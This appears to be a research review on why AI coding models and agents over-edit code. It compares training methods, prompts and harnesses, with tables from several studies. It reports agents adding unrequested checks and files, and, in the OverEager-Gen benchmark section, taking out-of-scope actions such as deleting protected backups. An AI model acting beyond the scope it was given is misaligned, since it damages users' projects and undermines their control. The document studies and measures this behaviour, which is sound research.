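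On two sets of Java bugs, PAFT increased the pass rate by up to 65.6% relative to standard fine-tuning and reduced the average edit distance by up to 32.6%. The relative gain in pass rate is large partly because the starting rates were low. On Defects4J, for example, one model solved 10.1% of the bugs with PAFT and 5.9% with AdaPatcher, an earlier method that uses preference training. The median edit distance was 42 with PAFT and 61 with AdaPatcher. Yang and colleagues caution that their main comparison tests the whole method, so the extra weight on copied tokens may not account for all of the gain.

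In one example comparing PAFT with standard fine-tuning, a loop in a Java program used `break`, which ends the loop, where it needed `continue`, which skips to the next item. The model with standard fine-tuning fixed this but also added a check for null or empty text that the bug didn't require. PAFT changed only the one word. The standard fine-tuning involved no reward for passing tests, though people often blame reinforcement learning for such additions. The model may have learned to add these checks from the fine-tuning examples or at an earlier stage of training.

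PAFT's fine-tuning, an edit-aware reward and a simple instruction to preserve the original code can all make edits smaller, so the success of any one of them is only weak evidence of why agents started making large edits.

### From small repair models to deployed agents

A correctness reward can substantially increase over-editing, but it doesn't always. In the two most informative experiments, the Qwen2.5-Coder models rewrote much more after correctness-only training, while the amount Qwen3-4B-Instruct rewrote probably changed little. The studies differ in their models, training data, prompts and length of training, any of which could explain the different results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct may already have had a strong tendency to rewrite, leaving less room for an increase. Or its correctness-only training may have been too weak to have much effect, since its pass rate ended up close to that of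 the smallest adapter.

Deployed agents differ from all of these models in ways that probably matter. The models in the three reward experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and they learned by returning whole functions or short programs. An agent in a large project usually edits files with tools and can't re-solve the task from scratch by replacing ten lines, so it should have less incentive to rewrite. On SWE-bench Verified, the median agent changes slightly less code than the developers do, which one wouldn't expect if agents had learned a strong preference for wholesale rewriting.

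The resemblance is closer when a user asks an agent to write or repair a single function. Frontier models sometimes solve such a problem again in a new way, and the growth seen in Ke and colleagues' experiment could plausibly explain some of that behaviour. It less convincingly explains why an agent finds the right line, fixes it, and then adds three input checks. Rewarding correctness could encourage an agent to add those checks as a hedge, but none of these training runs isolates that effect.

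The same three-way comparison would work for repository agents. Developers could train two copies of one checkpoint, one on test success alone and the other on test success with a penalty for unneeded blocks, then compare patches from the checkpoint and both copies. The penalty would take a lot of compute, since checking a patch with four blocks one at a time takes four extra test runs, and a training run may involve many thousands of patches. Comparing only the checkpoint and the copy trained on test success alone would take much less compute and would still show whether the reward had increased the number of unneeded blocks.

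## Could the cause lie outside the reward?

Before Ke and colleagues began their reinforcement learning, 26% to 37% of their models' passing repairs changed more lines than the known fix. The rewards in that experiment can't have caused those oversized repairs, which may have come from habits the models learned from code and demonstrations, or from requests that don't say how much to change. For agents that work in whole projects, the harness may matter too.

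### Habits learned from code and demonstrations

Much of the code in pretraining data is finished code. A file in a public project contains functions with their input checks and fallbacks in place, but not the small edits that produced them. A model trained to predict such files learns what a complete function looks like. When a user asks it to return a repaired function, it may write a complete version instead of copying the broken one with a single token changed.

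Fine-tuning could strengthen the habit of making unrequested changes. Developers such as Pan and colleagues keep the demonstrations that pass the tests, even if the patches contain unneeded code. About a quarter of the code blocks in the SWE-bench patches that Goel and colleagues studied were not needed to pass the tests, so a model that imitated those patches perfectly would write unneeded code at the same rate. Goel and colleagues recommend removing such blocks from training runs before fine-tuning. If imitation matters, a model trained on the trimmed runs should write less unneeded code than one trained on the originals, but they did not run this comparison.

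If imitation is the cause, agents should also write about as much unneeded code as the people they learned from. They roughly do when judged by the task tests alone, but this is only suggestive, because the two groups differ more under the stricter check.

### Over-editing before agent training

A sharper prediction is that models will over-edit even without reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested several open models on their small repairs. Two of the model families date from 2024, before nearly all of the public training sets for repository agents described earlier. The last column shows the excess edit distance after they added the clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible.

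| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (2024) | 80.3% | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) | 78.2% | 0.155 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 76.7% | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 81.2% | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 77.2% | 0.220 | 0.138 |

Llama 3.1 is a general-purpose model, but its excess is higher than the frontier average of 0.195. Pan and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-Coder models often got stuck repeating one action when used as agents, so those models had not mastered agent work either. Over-editing therefore doesn't seem to require reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

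These results don't show that the habit comes from pretraining, however. All five models were instruction-tuned, so they had at least one later stage of training, which may have included preference training or rewards on short coding problems. Comparing checkpoints of one model would separate the stages better, but the checkpoint from just after pretraining would be hard to interpret, because it might rewrite a function simply because it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

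Comparisons within one company's models are a rough substitute, and their results are mixed. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3 but with much more reinforcement learning, and R1's average excess is slightly higher (0.232 against 0.201). Among Anthropic's Sonnet models without extended reasoning, the excess fell from 0.278 in version 3.5 to 0.151 in version 4 and 0.101 in version 4.6. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks probably expanded over that period, which would contradict a simple rule that more of it produces larger edits. But Anthropic may have trained the later models to show restraint, or changed the fine-tuning examples, and outsiders can't tell which.

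Pretraining and imitation are a strong explanation for where over-editing starts, but they can't account for the growth in edits that Ke and colleagues saw when training rewarded only correctness.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Perhaps models rewrite code because they lack the skill to find the error. If so, larger models and models that get more time to think should make smaller edits.

Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Pass rates generally rose with size, but the excess did not fall steadily. It was 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one. (Both values are lower than in the table above, where the prompts left out visible tests.) The results for the smallest models are hard to interpret because the excess counts only passing repairs, and those models produced few. Among the larger models,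 though, greater skill clearly didn't bring a smaller excess.

Reasoning made little difference on average. The study's results include 19 models that ran both with extended reasoning and with little or none. With reasoning, the average excess was lower for 11 models and higher for 8, and the mean change across all 19 was almost exactly zero. That mean conceals some large effects in both directions:

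| Model | Excess with little or no reasoning | Excess with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.267 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.151 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5 | 0.397 | 0.438 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 |

Each average covers only the repairs that passed in that setting, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same repairs. Zhu and colleagues also compared seven of these model families using only repairs that passed both with and without reasoning, and the effect of reasoning still varied by model. For example, GPT-5.5's repairs became noticeably more complex with reasoning, but their excess didn't change.

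One would expect this if the problem were mainly how the model interprets the task. Extra reasoning can help a model come up with more cases to handle if it interprets the task as delivering robust code, or find the faulty line if it interprets the task as repairing one.

### What one added clause can do

The plain request to "fix and complete" a function arguably invites some extra work, especially since the prompt also contained the full specification. If that ambiguity caused the extra edits, adding the preservation clause should prevent most of them.

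It removed only about a third of the average excess, although the excess fell in all 50 settings. Added complexity fell by 26.6%. The excess fell most in the models that started with the most of it. GPT-5.5 with reasoning went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0.075 to 0.059.

Stronger wording can do more. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
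|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit cut the excess by 80% without any training, and the model made almost as many correct repairs as it did with the plain request. The limit suits this benchmark unusually well, because every known fix there touches one or two lines, and a user with a real bug rarely knows how many lines the fix will take. Still, the model evidently could already make small repairs.

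Differences between models also show that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 with the preservation clause still had more than twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it. Opus 4.7's training did more to keep its edits small than an explicit instruction did for GPT-5.5.

### Why the same advice seems to fail in whole repositories

Results from whole repositories appear to contradict this. Luo and colleagues sorted 28 repair systems by what their prompts said about patch size. Systems with an explicit instruction to keep changes small made 209% more changes than the developers, and systems with no such instruction made 191% more. Systems whose prompts limited size only implicitly produced the smallest patches, with 50% more changes than the developers. Goel and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that prompts for minimal changes "barely help" at this scale.

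Luo and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that an instruction against bloated patches is useless. Zhu and colleagues changed one clause and kept the model fixed, while Luo and colleagues compared different systems, which also differed in their models, tools and procedures. A team whose system writes bloated patches has more reason to add such an instruction, so the instruction could look useless even if it helped. Luo and colleagues describe their result as an association, not a cause.

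The two studies also measure different things. An agent can follow an instruction to preserve the original code and still add a new test file, which counts fully towards patch size in the repository study. "Keep the original" is also good advice for a one-token bug, because nearly all of the existing code is right. But a repository issue may need changes in several places, and an agent trying to make the smallest fix still has to work out what the issue requires.

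A second experiment by Luo and colleagues better isolates the effect of prompting. They gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch, and prompted it to make the patch more concise. Patches from four systems went from an average of 242% larger than the developers' changes to 18% larger. Prompting can therefore shrink repository patches a great deal, but each system lost 29 to 44 of the tasks it had solved (8 to 15%). The preservation clause, by contrast, slightly raised pass rates on small functions.

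The likely reason is that cutting a repository patch safely takes knowledge the prompt doesn't supply. Some code looks unnecessary but handles a case described in the issue or covered by a hidden test. When Goel and colleagues had models review their own patches, the cuts broke only 1.8% of patches but left most of the unneeded code in place. Cutting more aggressively would have removed some of the fix as well.

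Luo and colleagues built a tool, RECAP, to improve this tradeoff. It passes a finished patch to a separate model, Qwen-3.5-27B, which they trained to shorten patches using pairs of bloated and concise ones. They made many of the bloated patches by asking another model to add needless helpers, rewritten functions and case-by-case checks to a developer's patch. They first trained Qwen to imitate the concise patches, then used DPO to teach it to prefer the developer's patch to its own failed attempts at shortening.

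| Version of the shortening model | Changes beyond the developers' | Average tasks solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original patches) | +242% | 325 |
| Prompted, with no extra training | +37% | 293 |
| Trained by imitation only | +15% | 276 |
| Trained by imitation and DPO | +4% | 332 |

Imitation training taught the model to write smaller patches, but it cut too much and failed some tasks as a result. The second stage of training recovered those tasks and made the patches even smaller. So a model can learn to write compact repository patches that work, but telling the same model to do so without this training was not enough.

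The full version also fixed some failing patches. For SWE-agent, one of the four systems, it fixed 43 and broke 19 that had worked. Extra edits may have caused some of the 43 original failures, which would count against the idea that such edits are useful insurance. But the shortening model could equally have repaired the original bug, since it saw the issue and was free to rewrite the patch.

This evidence does not show how a preservation clause affects an agent while it is writing its first fix, which is when most unneeded code enters. To find out, researchers would need to run one agent on the same repository tasks with and without the clause and count the unneeded blocks. Goel and colleagues wrote prompts for an intervention experiment but did not run it.

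### What the harness adds

The harness, meaning the procedure around a model, is strongly related to patch size. In the comparison of 28 systems, those that revised their patches repeatedly made 406% more changes than the developers, against 96% for those that didn't. Systems that showed the model code selected by its structure made 73% more changes than the developers, against 221% for those that opened up the full repository. Several systems used the same model, which helps separate the effect of the harness from that of training.

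| Model | System | Changes beyond the developers' | Solved tasks whose patch includes tests or scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | +18% | 0 of 254 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AutoCodeRover | +21% | 0 of 231 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | +1,009% | 136 of 168 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Lingxi | +82% | 0 of 373 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Moatless | +133% | 4 of 354 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Refact | +654% | 200 of 372 |
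| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent | +691% | 43 of 333 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training reward was the same in all three of its rows, so it can't explain why the excess ranges from 18% to 1,009%. The last column suggests that leftover files explain much of the difference. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps and submits only the repair, while SWE-agent lets the model create files as it works, and many of them stay in the patch. This fits the finding that moving a model between harnesses hardly changed how much of its code was unneeded, since the harness seems to have a large effect on leftover files but a small one on the extra checks inside a fix. Leftovers don't explain all of the excess, because Moatless and Lingxi left almost no tests or scripts but still made far more changes than the developers.

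The harness matters even more for actions that exceed the agent's permission. Qu and colleagues built the OverEager-Gen benchmark to measure such actions on ordinary requests. Each of its 500 scenarios contains traps, such as a credentials backup that the agent shouldn't delete, and fixed rules check whether the agent triggered one. The benchmark includes a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggers fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. Three models ran in all four harnesses, and the table shows how often each did something out of scope.

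| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three harnesses are more permissive. It completed 74.8% of the tasks, compared with 70 to 74% for the others, so its lower rates didn't come from doing less of the work. But a harness that pauses can prevent an action without changing what the model would have done, so the lower rates don't show that the models were more restrained with OpenHands.

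The models also differ within a harness, by up to 15.9 percentage points in Claude Code, but their order changes between harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 was the most overeager of the three in Claude Code and the least in Codex CLI. If training had given each model a fixed level of eagerness, the order should have stayed roughly the same. A model might act more freely in a harness that resembles its training environment, but the study can't test that.

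Prompt wording had a large effect in a smaller experiment with 76 hand-picked scenarios. Qu and colleagues ran each one in Claude Code with and without a "Scope of consent" section that listed what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the section raised the rate of overeager runs from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. In the 500 main scenarios, which vary several other features at once, the gap between prompts with no stated boundary and prompts with an explicit one was only about 3 points and not statistically significant. Results from the small set were also less stable, since MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the section was 6.6% in one repetition and 21.1% in another. An explicit boundary probably helps, but 17 points is closer to its maximum effect than its typical one.

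The rules are somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, they flagged 25, and human annotators agreed with 19 of those flags. A permission prompt also doesn't stop an agent from adding an unneeded input check, because the agent already has permission to edit the file.

### A default that a prompt can override

Models make smaller edits when asked, so over-editing isn't due to a lack of ability. The "abstain or fix" prompt in FixedBench showed much the same about leaving code alone. This doesn't rule out training as a cause, because when a request doesn't mention edit size, the model falls back on a default that training sets.

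Sensitivity to prompts also doesn't show which stage of training set the default, because a preservation clause could override a habit from pretraining text, from imitated runs or from a reward. Ke and colleagues varied the training and kept the task the same, so the wording of the request can't explain why their models' repairs grew.

If an agent earns rewards under a training prompt like the one described earlier, which asks for general solutions, a lasting habit of broad fixes would come from both the prompt and the reward.

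To distinguish a model's default behavior from its ability to hold back, researchers could give each request, with and without the preservation clause, to checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If edits grew only when the clause was missing, the reward would have changed what the model does by default. If they also grew when the clause was included, the reward would have made the model worse at holding back when asked too, and better prompts would be a less reliable remedy.
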